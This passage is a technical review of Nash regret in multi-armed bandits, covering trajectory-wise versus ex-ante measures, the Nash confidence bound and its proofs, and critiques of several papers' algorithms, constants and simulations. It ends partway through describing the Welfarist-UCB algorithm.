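Barman and colleagues compared these possibilities in an appendix to the paper that introduced Nash regret. They rejected one variant, the geometric mean of the rewards people actually receive, as unreasonable. Suppose the best treatment succeeds 90% of the time, with success recorded as 1 and failure as 0. The chance that it succeeds for all of 50 patients is about 0.5%, and a single failure makes the geometric mean zero, so even a doctor who gives everyone the best treatment almost always gets zero.

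Their other variant takes the geometric mean within each run, then its expectation over runs. It replaces each patient's outcome with the mean outcome of the treatment the patient received. This averages over luck in how patients respond, but not luck in which treatment they get, before the geometric mean is taken. They used Jensen's inequality to prove that regret under this variant is never smaller than Nash regret. They noted that their guarantee for the rounds after the exploration phase also holds for this variant. They preferred the ex-ante version because the variant "does not conform to a per-agent ex ante assessment".

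Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, makes this variant the main object of study. The paper presents it as a new proposal, although the definition and the ordering were already in the 2022 appendix. Its name there is trajectory-wise Nash regret:

trajectory-wise Nash regret = μ* − E[ (μ_{I_1} × … × μ_{I_T})^(1/T) ]

Ghosh also studies the same difference without taking the expectation, so it varies randomly from run to run. Under a "high-probability" guarantee, this difference is small in at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs. This guarantee goes beyond the appendix and addresses the weakness of the expected value, since an algorithm whose whole result depends on one toss cannot satisfy it for small δ.

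The main argument for looking at trajectories is that a clinical trial happens only once, so an average over imaginary repetitions does not describe what happened to the patients. This argument has some force, but it supports a bigger change than Ghosh wants. The trajectory-wise measure still uses each treatment's mean, which is also an average over outcomes that mostly did not occur. Applied consistently, the argument supports using actual rewards, and so the variant that Barman and colleagues rejected.

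The order of exploration can affect ex-ante Nash welfare but not the trajectory-wise measure. Suppose a trial gives a useless drug to exactly 50 of the first 100 patients and a good drug to the other 50. If the drugs alternate in a fixed order, the 50 patients in the wrong positions have an expected reward of zero, so ex-ante Nash welfare is also zero. Shuffling the order gives each of the 100 patients an even chance of the good drug, and ex-ante welfare rises above zero. The trajectory-wise measure stays the same because shuffling doesn't change how many patients get each drug, so the two measures differ on whether shuffling makes the trial fairer.

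Ghosh adds analogies from other fields, including investment and evolutionary biology, where the geometric mean along one path determines long-run growth. Growth in those settings multiplies from round to round, because an investor carries this year's wealth into next year and a lineage that nearly dies out in one generation has few descendants in all later ones. In a trial, one patient's outcome does not multiply another's. The geometric mean there expresses a judgement about how much weight to give badly served patients, so the analogies offer little reason to apply it to trajectories.

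Ghosh's paper also misstates the Kelly criterion in its investment analogy. The criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, not expected wealth as the paper says. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking everything on heads at each toss maximises expected wealth, but it ruins the gambler at the first tail. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler stakes 20% of current wealth each time. The criterion also differs from the trajectory-wise measure, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the expected value of that sum depends on each round separately. The expected logarithm of a run's geometric mean is −2.30 for both coin-tossing algorithms, so the Kelly criterion would not distinguish them.

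### Cumulative log-regret

The same logarithm makes trajectory-wise regret manageable. Define the log-regret of a run as

R = (1/T) × ( log(μ*/μ_{I_1}) + … + log(μ*/μ_{I_T}) )

The geometric mean of the run is then exactly μ* e^(−R). Since 1 − e^(−x) is at most x, the regret of every run satisfies

μ* − (μ_{I_1} × … × μ_{I_T})^(1/T) = μ* (1 − e^(−R)) ≤ μ* R

A bound on R that holds in most runs immediately gives a high-probability guarantee. For the expected version, Ghosh applies Jensen's inequality to the convex exponential function and concludes that trajectory-wise Nash regret is at most μ* E[R]. Simply averaging the inequality above over all runs gives the same result.

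Ghosh describes the trajectory-wise measure as requiring control over the joint distribution of rewards across rounds. The measure does depend on that distribution, but the proof doesn't need to control it, because the expected log-regret E[R] is a sum of one expectation per round and is unaffected by dependence between rounds. By Jensen's inequality, the trajectory-wise regret is at most 1 − e^(−E[R]), so an algorithm with a small expected log-regret has small regret whichever way the expectation is taken. Both coin-tossing algorithms have an expected log-regret of 2.30, which gives a bound of 1 − e^(−2.30) = 0.90. This is accurate for the repeated toss but much too high for the single toss, whose actual trajectory-wise regret is 0.495.

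### What happens when an arm has mean zero

Log-regret is infinite if a run includes a pull of an arm with mean zero, because one such pull makes the run's geometric mean zero. The run's regret is then μ*. Ghosh proves that, for any algorithm with a positive chance of pulling every arm, there is a problem with a zero-mean arm on which trajectory-wise regret is at least μ* times the probability of ever pulling that arm.

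The earlier example, in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, shows why no algorithm can avoid this. In at least one arrangement of the arms, the first pull has at least a 50% chance of choosing the arm that gives 0, so trajectory-wise Nash regret is at least 0.5 for every T, however well the algorithm does afterwards.

The ex-ante measure gives a very different result. An algorithm that chooses the first arm at random learns which arm is better from a single reward and can give that arm to everyone else. The first person's expected reward is 0.5 and everyone else's is 1, so ex-ante welfare is 0.5^(1/T). With T = 1,000, Nash regret is about 0.0007.

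Ghosh therefore assumes that every arm has a mean of at least some positive number μ_min. The algorithm does not need to know μ_min, but the guarantees depend on it. Compared with pulling the best arm, a single pull of an arm with mean μ_min multiplies the geometric mean of a run by (μ_min/μ*)^(1/T). If T = 10,000, μ* = 1 and μ_min is one in a million, that pull lowers welfare by only about 0.0014. But if μ_min can shrink as T grows, requiring only that the means be positive gives little protection. In the problem that Barman and colleagues use to show the failure of plain UCB, one arm has mean 1 and the other has mean (2e)^(−T). One pull of the bad arm multiplies the geometric mean by 1/(2e), or about 0.18.

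### The round-robin algorithm and its guarantees

Ghosh's algorithm, Round Robin Nash Confidence Bound (RR-NCB), has two phases. In the first, it pulls the arms in rotation until the rewards from some arm add up to more than 3,780 log T. In the second, it always pulls the arm with the highest Nash confidence bound, an index whose uncertainty margin shrinks with the arm's observed average. If all means are at least μ_min, Ghosh proves that

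trajectory-wise Nash regret ≤ C_1 √(k log T / T) + C_2 k log T × log(1/μ_min) / T + 3k log(1/μ_min) / T²

where C_1 and C_2 are constants. For the high-probability guarantee, the user chooses δ in advance, and the algorithm replaces log T with log(8kT/δ) in both phases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the run is then at most

C_3 √( k log(kT/δ) / T ) + C_4 k log(kT/δ) × log(1/μ_min) / T

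for two further constants. Ghosh describes this as the first high-probability bound on Nash regret.

The proof bounds the log-regret of each phase separately. On the good event, the rotation ends within about 4,356 k log T / μ* rounds. Each of those rounds adds at most log(1/μ_min) to the total log-regret before the division by T, which produces the term with the floor. In the second phase, the algorithm never pulls an arm whose mean is μ*/64 or less. For the remaining arms, the logarithm is at most a constant multiple of the ordinary loss:

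log(μ*/μ_i) ≤ 64 (μ* − μ_i) / μ*

The usual UCB argument then bounds the total loss by order √(μ* k T log T), and multiplying by 64/T gives the leading term. The good event fails with probability at most 3k/T², which accounts for the last term of the expected bound.

Ghosh explains the rotation by noting that the bound μ*/k on each prospect has no counterpart along a single run. But the floor solves this problem, not the rotation, since the estimate for the first phase allows every pull to be as bad as the floor permits. Barman and colleagues had already analysed an algorithm with the same stopping threshold and index, but with random exploration. On their good event, its first phase lasts at most twice Ghosh's bound for the rotation, and the facts about its second phase are the same. With the floor assumed, Ghosh's argument therefore gives their algorithm a trajectory-wise guarantee of the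 same order.

The term with μ_min is of lower order only when log(1/μ_min) is small compared with √(T/(k log T)). Ignoring constants, with 25 arms and T = 10,000, it exceeds the leading term once μ_min falls below about 0.0014. With a million rounds, that threshold drops to about 4 × 10^(−24). For a fixed problem with positive means, the term therefore becomes negligible as T grows. But no single rate holds for all problems with positive means, as the example with mean (2e)^(−T) shows.

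For the expected version, the leading rate is optimal up to the logarithmic factor. Trajectory-wise regret is at least Nash regret, which is at least average regret, so the √(k/T) lower bound on average regret also applies to trajectory-wise regret. The floor on the means does not exclude the hard problems behind this bound, because their means are near 1/2.

Ghosh also states that in an individual run, regret is at least of order √(k/T) × log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. This cannot be right for small δ, because the logarithm grows without limit as δ shrinks, while regret never exceeds 1. Also, an algorithm that picks one arm at random and keeps it has no regret with probability at least 1/k, so no positive lower bound can hold with probability above 1 − 1/k. A weaker bound does hold. If regret is at most B with probability 1 − δ, its expected value is at most B + δ, so B cannot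 be much below √(k/T) when δ is much smaller than √(k/T).

### The simulations

Ghosh tested the algorithm on problems with a best mean of 0.9, averaging over 200 random seeds. One experiment had 25 arms, a worst mean of 0.1 and horizons T from 100 to 10,000. Trajectory-wise regret was larger than ex-ante regret. As T grew, both fell towards zero and the gap narrowed. In a second experiment, with T = 10,000, regret increased as the number of arms rose from 5 to 50.

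When both measures come from the same 200 simulated runs, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average of the runs' geometric means cannot exceed the geometric mean of the round-by-round averages. The order of the two measures is therefore not a finding, but how quickly the gap closes is informative. Ghosh writes that the trajectory-wise figure uses "realized rewards", but with noisy rewards that regret would not tend to zero even under perfect play, so the curves presumably use the arms' means.

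The simulated algorithm must also differ from the printed one. At T = 10,000, the printed threshold of 3,780 log T is about 34,800, and an arm whose rewards are at most 1 cannot accumulate that much reward in 10,000 rounds. The rotation would never end, and regret would not fall as T grew. With 25 arms and a best mean of 0.9, the second phase would not begin until the horizon reached around 1.5 million rounds. The paper does not give the constants behind its curves. With the constants in the proof, the leading term of the bound drops below 1 only for horizons of more than a billion rounds, so the theorem describes how fast regret falls as T grows but gives no useful guarantee for a trial of realistic size.

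A third experiment varied the worst mean from 0.12 to 0.40, with 25 arms and T = 10,000, and regret hardly changed. Ghosh takes this as confirmation that the floor has little influence. This is a weak test because log(1/μ_min) falls only from 2.1 to 0.9 over that range. A worst mean of one in a million would raise it to 13.8, and none of the experiments used a worst mean close to that small.

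## The Nash confidence bound

Ghosh's algorithm takes its index and stopping threshold from the 2022 paper in which Barman and colleagues introduced Nash regret. They needed a new algorithm because plain UCB can have a Nash regret close to 1, the largest possible value, however long it runs. Their algorithm changes UCB by starting with a phase of random exploration and then using a confidence margin that is smaller for arms with lower observed averages.

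### How plain UCB fails

The counterexample has two arms whose rewards are 0 or 1. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 every time. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability (2e)^(−T), which is about 10^(−7353) when T = 10,000, so in practice its reward is always 0. UCB uses the margin √(2 log T / n) and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

Let Z be the event that arm 1 would give reward 0 on each of its first T pulls. Z fails with probability at most T × (2e)^(−T). When Z holds, no reward depends on chance, so UCB pulls the two arms in one fixed order.

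Arm 1 comes up at least log T times in that order. If it came up less often, then arm 2 would get more than T/2 pulls. In the round when UCB pulls arm 2 for the (T/2 + 1)-th time, arm 2's index is 1 + √(4 log T / T), which is below 1.4 if T > 25 log T. Arm 1 has had fewer than log T pulls, so its index is above √(2 log T / log T) = √2, or about 1.41. UCB would therefore have pulled arm 1 in that round, a contradiction.

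A person served in one of arm 1's rounds has the prospect

m_t ≤ (2e)^(−T) + T × (2e)^(−T) = (T + 1)(2e)^(−T) ≤ e^(−T)

The first term is the mean of arm 1, and the second allows for the chance that Z fails. The last step holds because 2^T is at least T + 1. At least log T people have a prospect this small and nobody has a prospect above 1, so

(m_1 × … × m_T)^(1/T) ≤ (e^(−T))^(log T / T) = e^(−log T) = 1/T

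and the Nash regret is at least 1 − 1/T.

With T = 10,000, UCB gives arm 1 to 17 people, so average regret is very low, at 0.0017. Nash regret is higher because the timing of these pulls is predictable. If UCB tries arm 1 first, it returns to it in rounds 4, 8 and 13, which anyone who knew the two means could have predicted before the trial. Patient 13 is therefore almost certain to get the useless drug and has a prospect of nearly zero. If a lottery spread the same 17 pulls evenly over all 10,000 people, every prospect would be 0.9983 and Nash regret would also be 0.0017. Choosing the first arm at random would help only the first two patients, because the indices from round 3 on are the same either way.

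The counterexample works only if arm 1's mean shrinks very fast as T grows. If the mean were 0.01, pulling arm 1 about 17 times would still leave Nash welfare at about 0.99. So UCB may do well on a particular problem, but it cannot have a guarantee that covers all problems.

### Two shortcuts that do not work

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the arithmetic mean of the logarithms, but Barman and colleagues give two reasons why it doesn't work to run a standard algorithm on the logarithms of the rewards and use its known guarantee for average regret. First, the standard guarantees require a bounded range, and the logarithms of rewards between 0 and 1 can be arbitrarily far below zero. Second, an additive bound on the logarithms gives only a multiplicative guarantee for the rewards.

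The second reason is weak, because if the average logarithm of the prospects is within ε of log μ*, welfare is at least μ* e^(−ε), so regret is at most μ* ε, which is no more than ε. Bounding the average logarithm is the hard part.

Another problem is that the average logarithm of an arm's rewards is not the logarithm of its mean. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives 1 or 0.04 with equal probability. The second arm has the higher mean, 0.52, but its average logarithm is −1.61, compared with −0.69 for the first. An algorithm that maximised the average logarithm would choose the first arm and lose 0.02 in expected reward every round.

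The other shortcut is the regret decomposition that most textbook proofs use. If arm i has gap Δ_i = μ* − μ_i, ordinary total regret is the sum over the arms of Δ_i times the expected number of pulls of arm i, so a proof only has to show that the algorithm rarely pulls bad arms. Nash regret has no such formula, because it also depends on how the chance of pulling a bad arm is spread over the rounds. In the counterexample, the fixed schedule and the lottery have the same expected pull counts, but the fixed schedule has a Nash regret of nearly 1 and the lottery has a Nash regret of 0.0017.

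### Random exploration, then a new index

The basic algorithm of Barman and colleagues needs to know the horizon T. It works as follows:

1. For the first 16√(kT log T / log k) rounds, pick one of the k arms uniformly at random, with a new draw in every round.
2. Record the number of pulls n and the observed average μ̂ of each arm.
3. In every later round, pull the arm with the largest Nash confidence bound, or NCB, and update its record.

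NCB index of an arm = μ̂ + 4√(μ̂ log T / n)

In the exploration phase, each person has a 1/k chance of getting the best arm, so their expected reward is at least μ*/k. In the two-arm counterexample, this expected reward is about 1/2. With a million rounds, the phase lasts about 101,000 rounds, so Nash welfare is about 0.5^0.101 = 0.93. Nash regret is therefore about 0.07, compared with almost 1 for plain UCB.

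The exploration phase increases regret when the horizon is short. With two arms and T = 10,000, the phase takes up 82% of the run, and the Nash regret on the same example is 0.44. With 25 arms, the phase would fit into the run only once T reached about 20,000.

Random exploration followed by plain UCB would also solve this example. After about 50,000 pulls of the useless arm, its margin is too small for UCB to pull it again. The new index is needed when even the best arm has a low mean. With two arms of means 0.002 and 0 and a horizon of ten billion, each arm gets about 6.5 million pulls during exploration. If the margin is 4√(log T / n), the useless arm's UCB index is then 0.0075, well above the best arm's mean, and UCB would give the useless arm to about 70 million more people. Under NCB, the useless arm's index is exactly 0, so nobody gets it again.

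### A margin that shrinks with the average

Krishna and colleagues use UCB with the margin 4√(log T / n), so the constant is the same as in NCB and only the factor √μ̂ differs. For an arm with an observed average of 0.04 after 400 pulls, with T = 10,000, the two rules give:

| Rule | Margin | Index | Pulls until the index is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 4√(9.21/400) = 0.61 | 0.65 | about 700 |
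| NCB | 4√(0.04 × 9.21/400) = 0.12 | 0.16 | 28 |

The last column assumes that the observed average stays at 0.04. If the best arm has a mean of 0.5, UCB may need 25 times as many pulls as the Nash confidence bound to rule this arm out. The two margins are equal when the observed average is 1.

The NCB margin is 0 when an arm's observed average is 0, so NCB can abandon a good arm after an unlucky start. For example, an arm with a mean of 0.1 and rewards of 0 or 1 has a 12% chance of yielding only zeros in its first 20 pulls. NCB would then never pull it again if any other arm had yielded a positive reward. The exploration phase therefore protects good arms as well as early patients, because it pulls each arm enough times to make such a run of zeros very unlikely.

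Barman and colleagues call this confidence width novel, but earlier work on bandits with knapsacks had used something close to it. In those problems, every pull also uses up a limited resource. *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks* (2014) states the margin

√(γ μ̂ / n) + γ/n

where a larger γ gives more confidence, and traces it to work by Kleinberg and others from 2008. The extra term γ/n keeps the margin above zero for an arm that has paid nothing so far. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) uses a margin from the same source and notes that it is never wider than the standard order of 1/√n, up to logarithms. NCB leaves out the term γ/n and relies on the exploration phase instead.

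### The multiplicative Chernoff bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin to all arms with the same number of pulls. To make the margin depend on the mean, the proof needs a different inequality. Let n independent rewards lie between 0 and 1, with mean μ and observed average μ̂. For any δ between 0 and 1,

P( |μ̂ − μ| ≥ δμ ) ≤ 2 e^(−δ² n μ / 3)

Barman and colleagues call this Hoeffding's inequality, but it is usually called the multiplicative Chernoff bound because it expresses the error as a fraction of the mean. Setting δ = 3√(log T / (nμ)) makes the right-hand side 2/T³ and the error δμ equal to 3√(μ log T / n).

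The confidence margin can be narrower for arms with low means, because rewards between 0 and 1 vary little when their mean is close to 0. Since x² ≤ x for any reward x in this range, a reward with mean μ has variance at most μ, and the average of n independent rewards has a standard deviation of at most √(μ/n). For an arm with a mean of 0.04, the standard deviation of a single reward is at most 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin flip scored as 0 or 1.

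This reasoning fails if rewards can be negative. An arm that gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability has a mean of 0, but the average of n rewards from it still varies by about 1/√n. *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks* (2015) states a margin proportional to √μ for rewards in any interval from a to b. This cannot be right when a is negative, since the margin for this arm would be zero. The reasoning also fails for normally distributed rewards, because their mean doesn't limit their spread.

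The rewards also need an upper limit. An arm that gives a reward of 1,000 once in 100,000 pulls and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.01 but a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the limit is a known number b, the algorithm can divide every reward by b, and the margin in the original units becomes 4√(b μ̂ log T / n). Sarkar and colleagues object that this requires knowing a cap on μ* in advance. They later returned to plain UCB with a longer exploration phase, which avoids both restrictions.

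The condition that δ be at most 1 requires the arm's expected total reward, nμ, to be at least 9 log T. With T = 10,000 and a mean of 0.04, this takes about 2,100 pulls, so the inequality does not yet apply to the margin of 0.12 after 400 pulls in the table.

### The proof for the basic algorithm

Let u = √(k log k log T / T), the rate to be proved. Regret never exceeds μ*, so if μ* is less than 32u, the regret is too. The rest of the proof can therefore assume μ* is at least 32u.

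The good event has three parts:

- Every arm gets at least half its expected share of the exploration rounds, which is 8 log T / u pulls.
- For every arm with a mean above 6u, the observed average stays within 3√(μ_i log T / n) of the mean from then on.
- For every arm with a mean of 6u or less, the observed average stays below 9u.

These parts fail with probability at most 1/T, 2/T and 1/T, so the good event has probability at least 1 − 4/T. For the first part, T ≥ (k log k)² is sufficient. On the good event, the best arm has n μ* ≥ (8 log T / u) × 32u = 256 log T after exploration. This bound implies three lemmas.

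**The best arm's index stays at or above μ\*.** By the second part of the good event, the best arm's observed average is at least μ* − 3√(μ* log T / n). Since n μ* is at least 256 log T, this is at least (13/16)μ*. The margin is then at least 4√(13/16) ≈ 3.6 times √(μ* log T / n), which exceeds the largest possible shortfall of 3 times that amount. The constant is 4 rather than 3 because the margin must be computed from the observed average, which may be lower than the true mean.

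The second phase never pulls an arm whose mean is at most 6u. Such an arm's observed average is below 9u, and its margin is below 4√(9u × u/8), or about 4.24u. Its index is therefore less than 14u, while the best arm's is at least 32u.

**Every arm that survives is nearly optimal.** Suppose the second phase pulls arm i, and let n_i be its total number of pulls in the run. At its last pull, its index was at least as high as the best arm's, and so at least μ*. Combining this with the error bound for its observed average gives

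μ_i ≥ μ* − 8√( μ* log T / (n_i − 1) )

For UCB, the corresponding bound has no μ* under the root. The difference matters because a geometric mean depends on relative losses. Dividing by μ* gives a relative loss of at most 8√(log T / (μ*(n_i − 1))) for NCB and of order √(log T / n_i) / μ* for UCB. To bring the relative loss below one half, NCB needs on the order of log T / μ* pulls per arm, while UCB needs on the order of log T / μ*², which is a hundred times as many when μ* is 0.01. Sarkar and colleagues give this as the reason for choosing NCB. An exploration phase that gives each arm about √T pulls is long enough for NCB even when μ* is close to 1/√T, but for UCB only when μ* is at least about 1/T^(1/4).

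The proof now splits the product of the prospects into two phases. Let a be the fraction of rounds spent on exploration. Since each prospect in this phase is at least μ*/k, the phase contributes at least

(μ*/k)^a = (μ*)^a × e^(−a log k) ≥ (μ*)^a × (1 − a log k)

With the chosen length, a log k equals 16u.

For the second phase, Jensen's inequality replaces the prospects with the arms that people receive in a single run. Let N_i be the number of times the second phase pulls arm i. On the good event, the phase contributes the product over the arms of μ_i^(N_i/T), and each μ_i is at least μ*(1 − x_i), where x_i is the relative loss just described. An exponent remains on each factor, and the proof removes it with the inequality

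(1 − x)^b ≥ 1 − 2bx, for x between 0 and 1/2 and b between 0 and 1

The left-hand side is a concave function of x, so between 0 and 1/2 its graph lies above the straight line joining its values at those points. At 0 both sides equal 1. At 1/2 the left-hand side is 2^(−b), which is at least 1 − b, so the right-hand side is no larger at either end. The inequality fails at x = 1 when b is small because the left-hand side is zero there, just as one pull of a zero-mean arm makes the Nash welfare of a whole run zero. The exploration phase keeps every x_i at or below 1/2, since n μ* ≥ 256 log T bounds x_i by 8/√256 = 1/2.

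Taking b = N_i/T, and using the fact that n_i − 1 is at least N_i, the factor for arm i is at least

1 − (16/T) √(N_i log T / μ*)

Multiplying such factors loses no more than the sum of the individual losses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of √N_i over at most k arms is no more than √(k × ΣN_i), and so no more than √(kT). This is the same count of pulls that gives UCB its average regret. Putting the two phases together,

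Nash welfare ≥ μ* × (1 − 16u) × (1 − 16√(k log T / (μ* T))) × (1 − 4/T)

so the Nash regret is at most 16μ*u + 16√(μ* k log T / T) + 4/T. With three or more arms, this is no more than 32u + 4/T, which proves the rate √(k log k log T / T).

The factor √(k/T) comes from dividing T pulls among k arms, and √(log T) comes from requiring the confidence margins to hold throughout the run. The factor √(log k) comes only from the exploration phase, where the expected reward in a round can be as low as μ*/k, and the geometric mean turns that factor of k into log k.

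The length of the exploration phase follows from the same bounds. If it lasts L rounds, each arm gets about L/k pulls, so NCB works only when μ* is at least of order k log T / L. When μ* is smaller, the regret can be as large as μ*, and so can reach order k log T / L. Exploration adds regret of up to order L log k / T. Increasing L lowers the first term and raises the second, and they are equal when L = √(kT log T / log k).

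### Stopping when one arm has paid enough

A fixed exploration phase has to be long enough for the lowest μ* that matters, although a higher μ* would require much less exploration. Barman and colleagues' modified algorithm explores at random until the rewards from some arm add up to more than 3,780 log T, then switches to an NCB index with a constant of about 8.5 instead of 4. After n pulls, the best arm's rewards add up to about n μ*, so exploration ends when n is of order log T / μ*. NCB requires this many pulls, and the algorithm reaches that number without knowing μ*.

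Suppose T is 100 million and there are two arms, one with a mean reward of 0. If the other arm has a mean of 0.9, exploration takes about 155,000 rounds, compared with 1.17 million under the fixed rule. If its mean is 0.01, exploration takes about 14 million rounds. Exploration adds only about 0.001 to the Nash regret in both cases, because it lasts 90 times as long with the weaker arm but can lose only 1/90 as much reward per round.

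In general, μ* cancels in this way, and the loss from exploration is at most of order k log k × log T / T. For large T, this is much smaller than the loss in the second phase, so log k disappears from the leading term and the rate becomes √(k log T / T). The improvement comes from the stopping rule. Ghosh attributes it to the index, but the basic algorithm has the same kind of index and still has the extra factor.

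Because the first phase stops at a random time that depends on the rewards, the algorithm may be in either phase in a given round, and the argument for the lower bound of μ*/k no longer covers every prospect. On the good event, however, the second phase never pulls an arm whose mean is μ*/64 or less, so the person's prospect is at least about μ*/(64k) in either phase. The extra factor of 64 only changes log k to log(64k) in the smaller term.

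### When the horizon is unknown

Both versions use T in their index and in the length of exploration, but a clinic or website may not know how many people it will serve. The "anytime" version runs the modified algorithm in windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. It restarts in each window and uses the window's length W in place of T. At the start of each window, it also has a 1/W² probability of choosing to explore at random for the whole window.

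This small probability is there so that the proof can handle windows shorter than √T, where the modified algorithm's guarantees are too weak to use. In those windows, 1/W² is more than 1/T, so every prospect is at least μ*/(kT). The algorithm serves fewer than 2√T people in them, and together these people lower Nash welfare by a fraction of at most 2 log(kT) / √T. With two arms and a million rounds, the proof therefore guarantees up to 2,000 people a prospect of only μ*/2,000,000, which lowers Nash welfare by no more than 3%.

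The proof bounds the loss in each of the longer windows by the loss it would allow for a run of T rounds. There are about log T such windows, so the bound gains another factor of log T. Much of this is avoidable. In a window of length W, the Cauchy-Schwarz step gives √(kW), but the proof replaces it with √(kT). Because the windows keep doubling in length, their values of √W add up to less than 3.5√T, so keeping √(kW) would give a rate of √(k log T / T) + log(kT)/√T for large T.

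The three guarantees for Nash regret, with the constants from the proofs, are:

| Version | Random exploration | Rate | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, T known | 16√(kT log T / log k) rounds | √(k log k log T / T) | 32 |
| Modified, T known | until one arm's rewards exceed 3,780 log T | √(k log T / T) | 3,000 |
| Anytime, T unknown | as in the modified version, in each window | √(k log T / T) × log(2T) | 3,009 |

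### The size of the constants

All three rates are within logarithmic factors of the √(k/T) lower bound, and Barman and colleagues describe the guarantee for the modified version as essentially tight. But the constants are so large that, with 25 arms, the bound for the basic version falls below 1 only after about 1.15 million rounds, and the bound for the modified version only after about five billion. Going by these bounds alone, removing the √(log k) factor would help only with more than 10^3800 arms.

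That comparison makes the modified algorithm look worse than it is. Its constant of 3,000 is large because it also covers the regret from exploration, which shrinks faster than the leading term. Before the last simplification in the proof, the leading term is 24√(μ* k log T / T), so the modified version has the better bound for long enough runs.

The large stopping threshold, however, makes the algorithm assign people at random for a long time. In the anytime version, no arm can reach the threshold in a window of 32,768 rounds or fewer, because its total reward would have to exceed the number of rounds. The first 65,535 people are therefore all assigned at random, even if it is already obvious which arm is best. A practical version would need a much lower threshold, which the proof does not cover.

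The bounds must also hold for the hardest possible means. On an easy problem with fixed means, UCB's average regret falls at the faster rate of log T / T. The basic version cannot match this for Nash regret, because with means of 1 and 0 its exploration phase alone adds Nash regret of order √(log T / T). Barman and colleagues leave bounds that depend on the gaps between the arms to future work, as does Ghosh.

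For the modified version, the existing lemmas already give such a bound. On the good event, an arm with gap Δ_i that the second phase pulls at all gets at most about 144 μ* log T / Δ_i² pulls in total. Each of those pulls lowers Nash welfare by at most order Δ_i / T. Adding these losses to the cost of exploration gives a Nash regret of order

(log T / T) × ( k log k + the sum of μ*/Δ_i over the suboptimal arms )

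once T is large enough. The algorithm therefore does achieve the rate log T / T on a fixed problem, though this argument does not show whether the dependence on k and on the gaps is the best possible.

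## Ordinary confidence bounds after a longer exploration phase

Two later papers returned to the ordinary UCB margin and extended the guarantees to other values of p. This margin needs many more pulls than the Nash confidence bound when even the best arm has a low mean. Krishna and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that no arm has a low mean. In the 2025 paper by Sarkar and colleagues, the algorithm explores for longer when the means are low.

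### Explore-then-UCB

Explore-then-UCB, the algorithm of Krishna and colleagues, picks arms uniformly at random for a fixed number of rounds that depends on p, then follows UCB with the margin 4√(log T / n). In the table, q = −p for negative p, the rates omit logarithms, and the example exploration lengths are for 50 arms and T = 100,000.

| Range of p | Exploration rounds | Example | Regret rate |
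|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 1 | 16√(T k^p log T / log k) | 23,100 at p = 0.5 | √(k/T) |
| 0 | 16√(T k log T / log k) | 61,400 | √(k/T) |
| from −1 to 0 | 16√(T log T / k^q) | 6,460 at p = −0.5 | k^(3/4) T^(−1/4) |
| below −1 | 16√(T log T / k^q) | 343 at p = −2 | k^(1/2) T^(−1/(4q)) |

Krishna and colleagues explain that a long exploration phase treats a large group of people badly, so the phase should be shorter when p is more negative. At p = −2, each of the 50 arms gets only about seven pulls before UCB starts. The phase length also changes sharply at p = 0, from about 17,200 just below it to 61,400 at 0 and 8,700 just above it, because each range of p has a separate proof.

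The rates for negative p are weaker than they need to be. When exploration ends, the arms that UCB still pulls can have means of order √(k log T / L) below μ*, where L is the number of exploration rounds. For p ≥ 0, the proof accounts for this gap shrinking as the arms are pulled more, which gives the rate √(k/T). For negative p, the proof uses the initial gap to bound the loss in every later round. Since L is of order √T, the gap is of order T^(−1/4), and so is the bound. Accounting for the shrinking gap would give √(k/T), up to logarithms, for p between −1 and 0 as well, under the same assumptions.

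For p < −1, the last step of the proof is looser. If the q-th power of welfare has a relative loss of v, this step bounds the relative loss in welfare by v^(1/q). At p = −2, a 1% loss in the square of welfare gives a bound of 10%, although the true loss in welfare is about 0.5%, since √0.99 ≈ 0.995. This step is why q appears in the exponent of T. The proof gives the stated factor k^(1/2) only for p ≤ −2. For p between −2 and −1, it gives k^(1/4 + 1/(2q)), which is close to k^(3/4) when p is near −1.

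### The floor on the means

These guarantees assume that the mean of every arm is at least

32 √( k log T √(log k) / T^(1/4) )

In this formula T^(1/4) is under the square root, so the floor is of order √k T^(−1/8). Sarkar and colleagues restate it as order √k T^(−1/4), which is lower. Apart from the power of k, the lower version is closer to what the proofs require for p between −1 and 1, because about √T rounds of exploration are enough for UCB once μ* is above order T^(−1/4).

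Both versions are very restrictive at realistic horizons. With two arms and the same constant, the lower floor drops below 1 only for horizons beyond about 1.3 billion rounds, and the printed floor only beyond about 3 × 10^19. At shorter horizons, no problem with rewards between 0 and 1 satisfies the assumption, so the theorems do not apply.

Krishna and colleagues defend the floor on the grounds that it tends to zero as T grows and so "essentially reduces to a positivity constraint". This is correct for a fixed problem whose means are all positive, because it satisfies the assumption once T is large enough. Sarkar and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a regret of order T^(−1/4) would be as good as one of order T^(−1/2), because both tend to zero. They also point out that the floor excludes the two-arm example in which plain UCB fails.

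The objection is sound for a worst-case guarantee, which must cover means that shrink as T grows. With a million rounds, T^(−1/2) is 0.001 and T^(−1/4) is 0.032. The floor rules out best means between these values, which are too high for the trivial bound (regret never exceeds μ*) to give the desired rate and too low for the ordinary margin after √T rounds of exploration.

However, the assumption is stronger than necessary, because only the best mean, μ*, needs a floor. For p ≥ 0, the proofs use the floor only for the best arm, so the other means could be zero. Explore-then-UCB therefore handles the two-arm example, whose best mean is 1, even though the assumption rules it out. For negative p, the proofs use the floor on the other arms only to bound the loss from runs outside the good event. Restricting to the good event before applying Jensen's inequality makes that floor unnecessary.

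### Letting the data end the exploration

Sarkar and colleagues removed the floor with an algorithm called Welfarist-UCB, which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026. It needs to know T, p and a number σ that limits how noisy the rewards are. A reward X with mean μ is σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every real number λ,

E[ e^(λ(X − μ)) ] ≤ e^(σ²λ²/2)

Normal rewards with standard deviation σ satisfy this, and rewards in an interval of length b satisfy it with σ = b/2. The algorithm works as follows:

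1. Put the k arms in a random order and pull each of them once. Then draw a new random order and repeat.
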